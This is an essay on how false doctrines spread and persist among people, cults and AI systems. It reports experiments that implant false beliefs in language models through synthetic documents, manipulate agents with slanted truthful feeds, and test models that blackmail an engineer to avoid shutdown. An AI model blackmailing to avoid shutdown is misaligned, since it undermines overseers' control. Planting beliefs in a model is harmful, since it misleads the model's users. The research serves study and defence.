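Finding out about a filter later helps only a learner that remembers what came through it. The trusting reader reaches a score of +14.1 after seeing 40 recoveries and 12 failures, and would reach almost the same score, +14.0, after seeing 25 recoveries and no failures. Correcting for the editor's rule changes the first score to −5.7 and the second to +4.5. A reader who remembers how convinced they were, but not the counts, can't tell which correction to make.

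### Learning traps

A learner's data can be one-sided even without a censor, because what it chooses to try determines what it finds out. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat whatever has worked so far become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. They call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either.

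Suppose a learner can choose every day between two options. The familiar one always gives a reward of 5. The unfamiliar one gives 12 or 0 with equal chance, so it averages 6 and is the better choice. The learner tries the unfamiliar option once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. Half of all such learners get 0 on the first try and never go back. Of the others, a quarter get 0 on both of the next two tries, which brings their average down to 4, so they give up too. After three tries, five learners in eight have settled permanently on the worse option.

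A learner that underrates an unfamiliar option stops trying it, so it stops collecting the results that would correct the error. An overestimate corrects itself, because the learner keeps trying the option.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, describe a trap caused by attending to too few features. If only red mushrooms with spots are poisonous, someone who decides that all red mushrooms are poisonous will avoid them and never discover that the ones without spots are safe. In their experiments, people reliably fell into this kind of trap, even with several kinds of help that should have got them out.

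A cult could turn new members against outsiders without censoring anything. New members whose main contact with outsiders is preaching on doorsteps will meet many irritated people and may conclude that outsiders are hostile. After that, they will avoid even friendly outsiders by choice.

The hot-stove effect requires a source of reward, but any kind will do, so an AGI that cared only about proving theorems could be affected just as a person could. In Byrnes's design, the problem might begin even before the system acts, since the planner drops thoughts that the critic scores badly. Programmers can reduce the risk by making the system occasionally try options that seem inferior. This gives up some expected reward each time, and it is dangerous where one bad result could be disastrous. A remedy that sacrifices less is to let the learner see what happens to others who chose differently, provided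 the group doesn't also control those reports.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can control what a language model reads far more completely than any cult can control what its members read. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this control to study how deeply a model can come to hold a false belief. They chose 24 false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had an AI write papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and compared the results with asserting the claim in a persuasive prompt.

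Both methods affected more than direct answers. When asked for smart-oven software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, the models often worked from the false temperature. But when challenged, models tended to abandon the prompted belief and mostly kept the trained one. Telling a trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles reduced its belief only slightly. Trained models also kept the belief through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it.

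More thinking time made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. This resembles the newsletter reader who is still convinced but no longer has the tally. Training changes a model's internal connections without leaving it a list of documents to go back and discount.

Training on paraphrases of the original description, rather than on varied documents, produced beliefs that generalised less well. This is probably because agreement between a textbook, a news story and a research paper normally provides some independent support for a claim, although here all of them came from one description.

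The method worked much less well on claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Standard probes classed most implanted claims as true. A stricter kind, tested on a smaller model, distinguished most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but failed on the most plausible ones. The artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so even where the stricter probe succeeded, it may have detected the effect of those words rather than disbelief.

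All of these were isolated factual claims, whereas a cult's doctrine connects many claims and includes rules for how to live. The connections might make a doctrine sturdier, since each part supports the others, or they might create more conflicts with what the learner already knows. The experiment doesn't show which, but it is good evidence that a system can acquire a stubborn false belief from documents alone, without any threat or reward from a group.

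### Models raised on old books

Llama was trained on a large part of the web before anyone tried to mislead it. A model trained only on a restricted set of texts is a closer counterpart to a child raised inside a sect. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913.

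They tested the model on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how improbable each description was under the model, relative to its length. The model assigned markedly lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern Llama model's scores stayed comparatively flat. The comparison is necessary because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a similar model for Classical Chinese, likewise says that researchers should compare such a rise in improbability with a control. It also excludes from its list of true historical models a modern model that was further trained on old text. Like an adult convert, that model still has its earlier knowledge.

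Keeping modern material out of a model's training texts is hard. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their texts. For the later training in conversation, they accepted only answers made of words from the source passage, plus a few function words. Modern material has leaked into other projects. Talkie-1930, whose texts are supposed to stop before 1931, correctly names the American president of 1936, and a model of Victorian London sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". If researchers who control every page can't seal a learner off completely, a cult with telephones and neighbours will find it harder still. But a stray fact doesn't amount to a correction, because a model can learn a president's name without learning what else is missing.

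*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows what can happen when a question falls outside a model's training data. When asked in Classical Chinese about the internet, the model described manufacturing quotas in the language of Qing dynasty officials. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. The grammar was flawless, so a reader could not tell from the style that the content was wrong.

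Small language models often produce fluent nonsense, whatever their training data. The same work found that GPT-2 XL, a small English model trained on web pages, would continue a sentence about Benjamin Franklin inventing the smartphone in 1776. This example therefore doesn't establish that narrow training produced a closed mind, in which old concepts absorb whatever is new. Only the choice of Qing officials and ritual jade comes clearly from the narrow data.

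Historical models also reproduce old moral attitudes, at least well enough for researchers to use the models as stand-ins for people of the time. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants could question Talkie-1930 before predicting whether it would judge various situations good, bad or neither. A brain-like AGI that read the same texts would learn about these attitudes but might not adopt them.

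Nobody chose these texts to promote a doctrine, although nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's texts came from books that Harvard's library had acquired and kept. The models are therefore better evidence about missing information than about deliberate slant.

### True statements, unsupported conclusions

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in deliberate slant. The researchers took 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events and tried to make AI agents accept them through posts that did not state them. One agent, the Writer, assembled truthful material around a rumour. An Editor arranged it into a sequence of posts, and a Director checked the posts against the sources and asked for revisions. The target agent read the feed and reported what it thought had happened before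 learning the rumour and judging whether the feed supported it.

Posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The target concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In the material about a siege in a Sydney café, the target took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages.

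Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours, often with high confidence. In two-thirds of the combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended in acceptance after the agent rated its confidence in its own report at 0.8 or more. Asking two smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours, perhaps because they elaborated the story without checking its connections.

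Some rumours turn out to be true, so the figures measure how often agents went beyond the evidence, not how often they were wrong. A tendency to agree does not fully explain the results, because acceptance was 26.8 per cent when a single agent wrote the *Charlie Hebdo* feeds from one prompt, compared with 77.0 per cent for the full procedure.

Bayes' rule shows why true posts can be poor evidence. If an ordinary reporter mentions Merabet early, that may be evidence about the order of events. But an editor who wants readers to think Merabet died first will mention him early whether he did or not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The targets could not have known that such an editor existed. A useful further test would be to tell half of them and measure how much less they accepted.

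Hu and colleagues also showed models each post on its own and picked the one that most increased belief in the rumour. On average across six models, removing this post turned acceptance into rejection in 15.5 per cent of the slanted feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent for removing another post at random. Yet adding it to ordinary reports about the same event didn't consistently increase belief. Much of its influence depended on the surrounding story, so a censor who only looked for false or inflammatory posts would miss it.

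### Documents that change conduct

False beliefs can change what a system does without changing its goals, as with the misinformed doctor. In language models, documents can also change behavior more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using fictional scenarios in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

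Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although neither the documents nor the stories dealt with the blackmail scenarios. In a separate series of tests, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised other people on their dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader audit.

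If this holds more widely, someone who wanted to spread a doctrine among language models would do better with stories and explanations than with commands. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on expectations about AI that it formed from its original training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Stories may therefore work by changing which character the model plays. They could not work this way on a brain-like AGI, though it might imitate the stories' characters if its reward function made it admire them.

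The effect on language models may also be narrower than these figures suggest. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who were describing the methods that worked best on their tests and whose own drills carried over badly. They also found that models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

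Poor generalisation would limit training on a sect's documents as much as training on a safety team's. A model might express the sect's doctrine in conversations that resembled its training and behave normally everywhere else. That would make the doctrine less powerful but harder to find, especially since Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Defences

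Prior knowledge helps a learner resist a false doctrine, but filtered evidence can eventually overcome it. Someone who trusted the newsletter and began with odds of a million to one against the sect's cure would slightly favour it after the first hundred patients and be almost certain of it after the second hundred. Broad knowledge protects a learner better than strong initial doubt. The inverse cube law conflicts with so much else in physics that a model can notice the error in many ways, whereas little else depends on the correct temperature for a cake. A brain-like AGI that starts with a nearly empty world model has no such protection at first, so whoever chooses its earliest data has the most influence over it.

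Independent sources can repair the damage fairly quickly. Each uncensored result lowers the log odds of the false cure by 0.19 on average, so the trusting reader would need about 73 of them to get back to even odds. These results have to come by a different route, because adding more readers of the same newsletter doesn't help. Hu and colleagues had groups of five model agents read each slanted feed and take a majority vote, and the groups still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours. A further model that reviewed the feed and all five reports, but had no new evidence, did hardly better, accepting 57.7 to 69.5 per cent.

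**Inference from what is missing** is the most direct answer to a censor, and it can work even without a list of patients. If a reader starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the editor hides 80 per cent of failures, the 52 reports leave them at about 53 to 1 in favour of the doctrine, instead of the trusting reader's 1.3 million to 1. With a 10 per cent suspicion, the odds are about 5 to 1, and with 50 per cent they are slightly against the doctrine. A little suspicion matters this much because a false doctrine with a dishonest editor fits the reports nearly twice as well as a true doctrine with an honest one. More reports in the same proportions would therefore weaken the suspicious reader's belief but strengthen the trusting reader's.

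This calculation is generous because it assumes the reader has guessed the editor's exact rule. Real filters are harder to guess, but a learner can still ask what evidence a claim should have and check whether it is there. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that does this. It raises an alarm when a feed strongly promotes a claim but no single post would establish it. The alarm went off for 91.1 per cent of the slanted feeds and 4.4 per cent of ordinary ones about the same events. Giving the agents the monitor's assessment made their judgements 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

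The monitor can't recognise when several posts together prove a claim, and a missing proof doesn't make a claim false. When the researchers built the same kind of feed around claims that were not rumours, only 38.8 per cent of the feeds contained direct support. A learner can also become too suspicious. If it blames a hostile editor whenever a recovery fails to appear, no number of failures will count as evidence against the cure. A group can encourage this habit by discrediting critics in advance.

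## Doctrines that explain away contrary evidence

A self-sealing doctrine is a belief system that includes an explanation of why followers should discount contrary evidence or critics. It can work even when followers see all the evidence, because it changes how they interpret it. A group with such a doctrine therefore has less need to keep its members away from newspapers and worried relatives.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

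The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, a person doesn't hear some relevant voices. This can happen by accident, for example when someone gets most of their news from friends they chose for their company. In an echo chamber, members share core beliefs that include reasons to distrust everyone outside, so they may hear outsiders every day and still learn nothing from them.

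The trusting reader of the sect's newsletter was in a bubble, and a few dozen uncensored results would have got them out. The same results would do little for someone in an echo chamber, who would assume that an enemy of the sect had collected them. Nguyen criticises researchers who dismiss worries about both bubbles and echo chambers by showing that most people read news from across the political spectrum. Their data are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, because people can regularly read a newspaper they don't believe.

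Distrusting outsiders can be reasonable. Nobody can check everything, so people rely on doctors whose exams and licences they trust. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during the party's rise would have been right to think that most people around them were untrustworthy and hostile to the truth. Someone who thought the same in an ordinary town would be badly wrong, though the two might reason in exactly the same way. It is therefore hard to recognise a self-sealing doctrine without knowing something about the outsiders.

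One of Nguyen's examples is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum devoted to the theory, went into the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other forum members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy's power.

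### What predicting criticism achieves

Cult leaders often warn their followers what critics will say. The philosopher Endre Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that such a warning can change how a listener ought to respond to the critics later. A listener who is justified in believing a speaker is also justified in assuming the speaker has looked at a fair sample of the evidence. If the speaker mentions some contrary evidence and dismisses it, the listener has reason to think the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby calls the exploitative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming", but thinks they have honest uses too. A doctor might warn new parents about misleading claims they will find online, because the parents have no time to study immunology.

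Nguyen imagines a cult whose leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control all outsiders and will make them call the group lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the leader's prediction comes true, which seems to give the followers a reason to trust the leader more.

People will call this group lunatics whether or not there are ghosts, so the group's correct prediction that they would is hardly evidence for ghosts. The claim that critics are under the ghosts' control is what protects the doctrine, because it lowers the critics' credibility.

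Suppose a member gives a doctrine a 0.60 chance of being true and then meets a critic who says it is false. A reliable critic errs 10 per cent of the time. An unreliable critic says "false" 90 per cent of the time, whatever the truth. If the member thinks that critics are 70 per cent likely to be reliable either way, the chance of hearing "false" is

- 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 if the doctrine is true
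- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90 if the doctrine is false

The member starts with a belief of 0.60, which is odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 0.34/0.90 gives 0.57, so the belief falls to 0.36. These numbers stay the same if the leader has merely predicted that critics will disagree.

Now suppose the doctrine includes the claim that outsiders are corrupt, so that critics are only 10 per cent likely to be reliable if the doctrine is true, but still 70 per cent likely if it is false. If the doctrine is true, the chance that a critic calls it false rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The odds fall only from 1.5 to 1.37, and belief to 0.58.

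One critic is easy to dismiss, so the table also shows what happens when ten critics all say "false".

| What the member assumes about critics | One critic | Ten critics, each reliable or not independently | Ten critics, all reliable or all unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent likely to be reliable either way | 0.36 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| 10 per cent if the doctrine is true, 70 per cent if it is false | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

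Ten critics bring belief down to 0.37 even if members distrust each one separately. Belief holds up much better if members also think the critics are all reliable or all unreliable together, as they would be if a single conspiracy controlled them. Ten critics then leave belief at 0.57, as would a thousand. Nguyen describes this as the reverse of the error that flooding exploits, because a conspiracy theorist gives independent scientists too little weight by treating them as copies of one source.

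This calculation follows Bayes' rule at every step, but it starts from faulty assumptions about who is reliable. A machine that calculated perfectly from those assumptions would reach the same conclusions, even if it felt no loyalty to the leader or fear of outsiders. The mechanism applies to any learner, human or artificial, that depends on testimony, because such a learner has to estimate how far to trust each source.

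In the table, criticism never raises belief in the doctrine. It could do so only if a critic were more likely to attack the doctrine if it were true than if it were false, which is possible only under extreme assumptions. For example, if unreliable critics say "false" 99 per cent of the time, and a true doctrine would mean that only 5 per cent of critics were reliable, one critic's attack raises belief from 0.600 to 0.605.

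### Does the warning add anything?

*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) argues that Begby attributes an effect of earlier trust to the warning. If a stranger says that it is 2 p.m. but that other people will say it is 4, the listener should trust the stranger less than if the stranger had only given the time. Begby replies to such cases that pre-emption works best on contentious subjects, where the listener can see why others might want to mislead them. Butzer therefore considers a contentious one, the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision on abortion. A passer-by who predicts the opposing argument gives the listener no good reason to ignore it. A professor of constitutional law does give one, but only because the listener already has grounds to trust the professor over most people who will disagree. If the professor warns that other law professors disagree, the warning is evidence against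 the professor's view.

Butzer argues that pre-emption, in which a leader warns members that critics will call the doctrine false, mostly affects how early members learn of the disagreement. A member who trusts the critics should lower their confidence in the doctrine to 0.36 on hearing the warning, and should not lower it again when a critic confirms it. Begby has replied that pre-emption still works when the listener trusts one expert and knows nothing about the other, but Butzer gives the same answer to that case.

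Butzer's argument is convincing for bare predictions of disagreement. But he deliberately leaves out Begby's other kind of pre-emption, in which the speaker discredits the source, and that is the kind in the second row of the table. His argument also implies that a leader's earlier credibility matters more, because followers have to believe the leader's account of outsiders before it can protect the doctrine. A human leader can get that credibility partly through affection and admiration. With an AGI that had no social drives, someone would have to earn it another way, perhaps by first being right about many small things that the AGI could check, and only then making claims that it couldn't.

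The same kind of checking can work against a doctrine. Suppose the member in the second row tests a critic on two statements that the member already knows to be true. A reliable critic is 90 per cent likely to get each one right, and an unreliable critic 10 per cent. If the critic gets both right, the member's belief in the doctrine falls from 0.60 to 0.19, before anyone has mentioned the doctrine. The slander that protected the doctrine made a reliable critic very unlikely if the doctrine was true, so finding one is evidence against it. If the critic then calls the doctrine false, belief falls to 0.05.

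This test only works if critics are about as reliable on the doctrine as on other subjects. If a group teaches instead that its enemies tell the truth about small things in order to win people's confidence, passing the test proves nothing.

### Protective assumptions and what they cost

Philosophers call an argument that explains away contrary evidence an immunising strategy if defenders bring it in from outside the belief system. If the protection is part of the belief system itself, they call it a defence mechanism. A healer who explains a failure by saying that the patient's relatives must have doubted is using an immunising strategy. A sect that teaches from the beginning that healing works only for people of perfect faith has a defence mechanism, because it can blame every failure on a lack of faith. Vagueness can also protect a doctrine, since a prophecy of "great upheaval" will fit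 nearly any year.

Scientists also protect their theories with extra assumptions, and sometimes they are right to. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune with a telescope. One of those who had proposed it, Le Verrier, then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing Newton's theory.

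Gershman uses Bayes' rule to divide the blame between a central belief and an auxiliary assumption, which links the belief to what people should observe. When an observation contradicts the two together, the formula he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens can be written as

odds on the central belief after = odds before × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is how likely the auxiliary assumption was to be true, supposing that the central belief was true.

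An entrenched belief survives contrary evidence best when people can attribute the failure to something they are less sure of. Suppose the members of a sect are 90 per cent sure that their leader receives true messages, which is odds of 9 to 1. The latest message seems to foretell a flood on a particular day. If they were only 50 per cent sure they had read it correctly, a dry day would halve the odds to 4.5 to 1, leaving them 82 per cent sure of the leader. If they were 90 per cent sure of the reading, the odds would fall to 0.9 to 1 and their belief to 47 per cent.

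A doctrine that explains failed prophecies as misreadings can't survive repeated failures for ever. If each new prophecy has a 50 per cent chance of being misread, the fourth failure brings the odds that the doctrine is true down to 0.56. A leader can slow the decline by making each message more obscure, but then the messages predict less and impress people less.

The formula favours the doctrine because it assumes that whatever replaces the failed assumption predicts the awkward result perfectly. Gershman argues that people tend to prefer explanations of this kind, with a few causes that have definite effects. Conspiracy theories fit this preference well, although each excuse usually needs another to support it. He doesn't claim that believers really reason this way. Motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true, could explain much of the same evidence.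 He argues that an observer can't tell from stubbornness alone which of the two is at work.

### The flood that did not come

Under Gershman's formula, a failed prophecy can leave faith nearly intact but can't strengthen it. Yet the most famous study of a failed prophecy seemed to show believers becoming more fervent.

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said she received messages from beings on other worlds. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. The researchers and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. Neither the saucer nor the flood arrived. Before dawn, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread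 so much light.

In the book's account, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance. Some members had given up jobs or possessions for a belief that now looked foolish, and each new convert would make it look less so. The book also reported that most members who waited for the flood alone lost their faith, while most who waited together kept it.

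Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archival papers. In Kelly's account, the group was already seeking converts well before the flood failed to come, and soon afterwards the members abandoned their beliefs and the group fell apart. Kelly also concludes that the researchers interfered heavily in what they were supposed to be observing. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken acted as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the climax.

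If Kelly is right, the group in *When Prophecy Fails*, the classic example of people clinging to a refuted doctrine, mostly gave its doctrine up. Even without Kelly's findings, the group would be a poor guide to ordinary cults, because it was small, observers made up much of it, and they supplied some of the support that was meant to explain why members kept believing. The theory of dissonance also rests on many later experiments, so it does not depend on this book alone.

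Martin went on receiving messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Her case fits Gershman's analysis fairly well, because she lost a prediction but kept the belief that her contacts were real. Some larger movements have done the same. When Christ did not return in 1844 as the American preacher William Miller had predicted, many followers left. Others concluded that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and they went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Groups that dissolve soon after a failed prediction leave fewer records, so the known cases probably exaggerate how well faith survives.

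### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

Contrary evidence can sometimes properly strengthen a belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing White reasonably concludes that Smith is the better player, and the one who thinks Smith is playing Black just as reasonably concludes that Jones is.

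Jern and colleagues prove more generally that if two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must move their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they start. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if the meaning of the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. In the chess game this was who had the white pieces, and in an echo chamber it is whether outsiders are honest. When the researchers assigned random probabilities to such situations, the two people's beliefs moved further apart in about 5 to 12 per cent of trials.

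Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Batson had people read a story about church leaders covering up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and people with weaker beliefs became less certain. Batson suspected that the believers were reacting defensively. Jern and colleagues suggest that the believers may instead have expected a true faith to attract more attacks than a false one. With the illustrative probabilities they chose, a believer's confidence rises from 82 to 87 per cent and a sceptic's falls from 18 to 14. They don't claim that Batson's readers thought this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

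The researchers gave 417 online participants a made-up medical case to gain more control over what people assumed. The patient had one of four diseases, which belonged to two classes, and two tests gave conflicting results. In one condition, the result that contradicted the likelier class pointed to a very rare disease, so Bayes' rule implied that participants should dismiss that result and become more certain of the likelier class. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43 per cent became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition where the results did not single out a disease. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Participants' starting beliefs therefore changed how they read the evidence in roughly the direction Bayes' rule implies, but many did not follow the rule at all. Participants also had no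 attachment to the diseases.

There is a limit to how much of a cult member's certainty this kind of argument can excuse. In a Bayesian learner, the average of the beliefs it might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the belief it holds now. In the example of the discredited critics, a critic has an 85.2 per cent chance of saying "false", which lowers belief to 0.577. There is also a 14.8 per cent chance that the critic says "true", which raises it to 0.730. The average is

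0.852 × 0.577 + 0.148 × 0.730 = 0.600

Hearing the critic can rationally raise the member's belief only if it could also have lowered it. Dorst uses this property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* to argue that standard rational models can't fully explain political polarisation, because people's views often drift in directions they could have predicted. By the same reasoning, finding no captive children should have counted at least slightly against the Pizzagate forum's theory, since its members would surely have treated finding some as strong evidence for it.

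A developer could test an AI system for this by asking it, before showing it the result of an investigation, how each possible result would change its confidence. If every possible result would make it more confident, it isn't updating by Bayes' rule. A system that only has bad starting assumptions about its critics would pass.

### A planner that avoids unwelcome thoughts

A perfect Bayesian has no preference about which answer turns out to be true. A brain-like AGI might have one, because in Byrnes's design the planner drops thoughts that the critic scores badly. This is a good way to discard bad plans, but the same process handles thoughts about what is true. If a doubt about a doctrine scores badly, the planner may drop it before working out its implications.

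Suppose ten considerations bear on a doctrine. Five would each double the odds in its favour, and five would each halve them. A system that thinks through all ten ends up with the odds it started with. If it drops three of the five unfavourable ones, it multiplies the odds by 2⁵/2² = 8. It can weigh each remaining consideration correctly and still become far too confident, because its own planner has left out contrary evidence, as the editor of the sect's newsletter would. The system would find this harder to detect than omissions by an outside editor, since it would have to notice which thoughts it had not finished.

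Byrnes also proposes a more direct route, in which the critic's score feeds into the world model as additional data. A system that liked a leader might then take that as a sign that the leader was honest and competent. Psychologists call this the halo effect in people. A brain-like system may not need such a signal, because its world model might learn which qualities go together without it.

Byrnes expects future AI to have motivated reasoning and halo effects much as humans do, but thinks this may not matter very much, because experience corrects these errors in practical matters. A delivery robot that avoids thinking about its battery will end up stranded, and its critic can learn that thoughts about the battery lead to good results. There is no such correction for a doctrine whose promises concern the distant future, or one whose errors harm only other people, so these doctrines would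 be the most likely to survive in an otherwise very competent system.

Fear can make people dwell on a thought as well as avoid it, as when they lie awake worrying about illness or debt. Whether an AGI avoided its doubts or dwelt on them would depend on the details of its design.

Like the hot-stove effect, this mechanism doesn't depend on social drives. An AGI that cared only about proving theorems might avoid looking closely at a weak step in a long proof. A group that wanted to exploit this tendency would have to connect its doctrine with something the system already valued. Programmers could make doubts more attractive by rewarding the system for finding its own mistakes, but they would have to make sure it didn't start inventing them.

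### Thirty agents and a weather forecast

Researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh a source's credibility against the plausibility of its claims. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), Banerjee and Moghaddas gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. A prompt told the model how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and asked it to answer "adopt" or "decline". The threshold is the number of accepting peers at which the model is equally likely to adopt or decline.

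Mistral's threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The source mattered as much as the forecast. Qwen accepted a plausible forecast from three expert peers, but needed 9.4 if the prompt described the peers as known for spreading rumours. In another test, the peers were always professional meteorologists, and changing one sentence about how reliable they had been moved Mistral's threshold by up to 8.9 peers. A group that discredits outsiders in advance relies on the same effect, although in this test the models had no other information about the meteorologists to weigh against that sentence.

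Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected thirty agents in a network, where each could see how many of its neighbours believed the forecast. Belief spread further when an agent's neighbours also tended to be each other's neighbours, as in a close-knit group. With Qwen, an average of 67 per cent of agents in these networks ended up believing the forecast, compared with 43 per cent in random networks with the same number of connections.

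To look for lock-in, Banerjee and Moghaddas added "zealots", agents that never gave up the belief. They raised the share of zealots in steps from zero to 40 per cent and then lowered it again. It took a considerable share of zealots to establish an implausible forecast, but once every agent believed it, they all kept believing it after the last zealot was gone. The researchers measured lock-in by the area between the path up and the path down. For Qwen, it was 0.067 for the plausible forecast, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one. The order was the same for Mistral, and for Qwen with claims about commuting times.

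Belief stayed at its maximum for all three forecasts as the zealots were removed, so the results don't show that agents hold absurd beliefs more tightly than sensible ones. The area was largest for the implausible forecast because that forecast was the hardest to establish. The agents' neighbours also still believed after the zealots had gone, so this is lock-in of a group, and we can't infer from it how long a single agent would keep the belief among people who rejected it.

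The agents' personalities made the biggest difference. Qwen agents whose prompts described them as very trusting adopted even the implausible forecast when a single peer accepted it. Agents described as sceptical or highly independent never adopted any forecast, however many peers accepted it. As with the simulated people in the radicalisation study, the models may just have been playing the characters they were given. The sceptical and independent agents also rejected the ordinary forecast of 22°C along with the implausible one. An agent that distrusts everybody would resist a cult's recruiters, but it would also resist anyone trying to talk it out of a false doctrine it had already accepted.

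The experiment also differs from a cult in other ways. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. An agent "believed" the forecast only in the sense that its next prompt stated that it currently did. The agents couldn't look up the right answer, there was no rival forecast, and the forecast gave no reason to distrust anyone who doubted it. A closer test would spread a claim that included an explanation of why doubters were lying, then measure how many honest doubters it took to make agents abandon the claim.

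## Refusing and leaving

Most people whom cults approach don't join, and many who do join leave within a few years. These rates roughly indicate how strong a group's methods are. The reasons people leave also matter for artificial reasoners, because some of the needs that draw members in can later help them leave.

### How many join and how many stay

The best-known figures come from Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker began the research after a young member of the Unification Church complained that a sociologist was about to give a paper on the church using only press reports and the account of one disaffected former member. Barker insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members, from which she randomly chose people to interview, usually for eight hours or more.

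Barker also tracked more than a thousand people who agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90 per cent of them did not join, and that most of those who joined chose to leave within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) gives the two-year figure as a share of everyone who attended. Galanter's American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed 104 people through a similar series of workshops at around the same time.

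| Stage | Barker, London | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Continued after the first two days | – | 29% |
| Joined | 10% | 9% |
| Full-time members two years later | 4% | – |

In Galanter's study, 71 per cent of participants dropped out after the first workshop. Those who continued already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Just under a third of those who continued, about nine people, went on to join. Galanter found that these joiners had weaker outside ties than the roughly twenty late dropouts, but the same beliefs. A comparison this small could easily have missed a moderate difference in belief.

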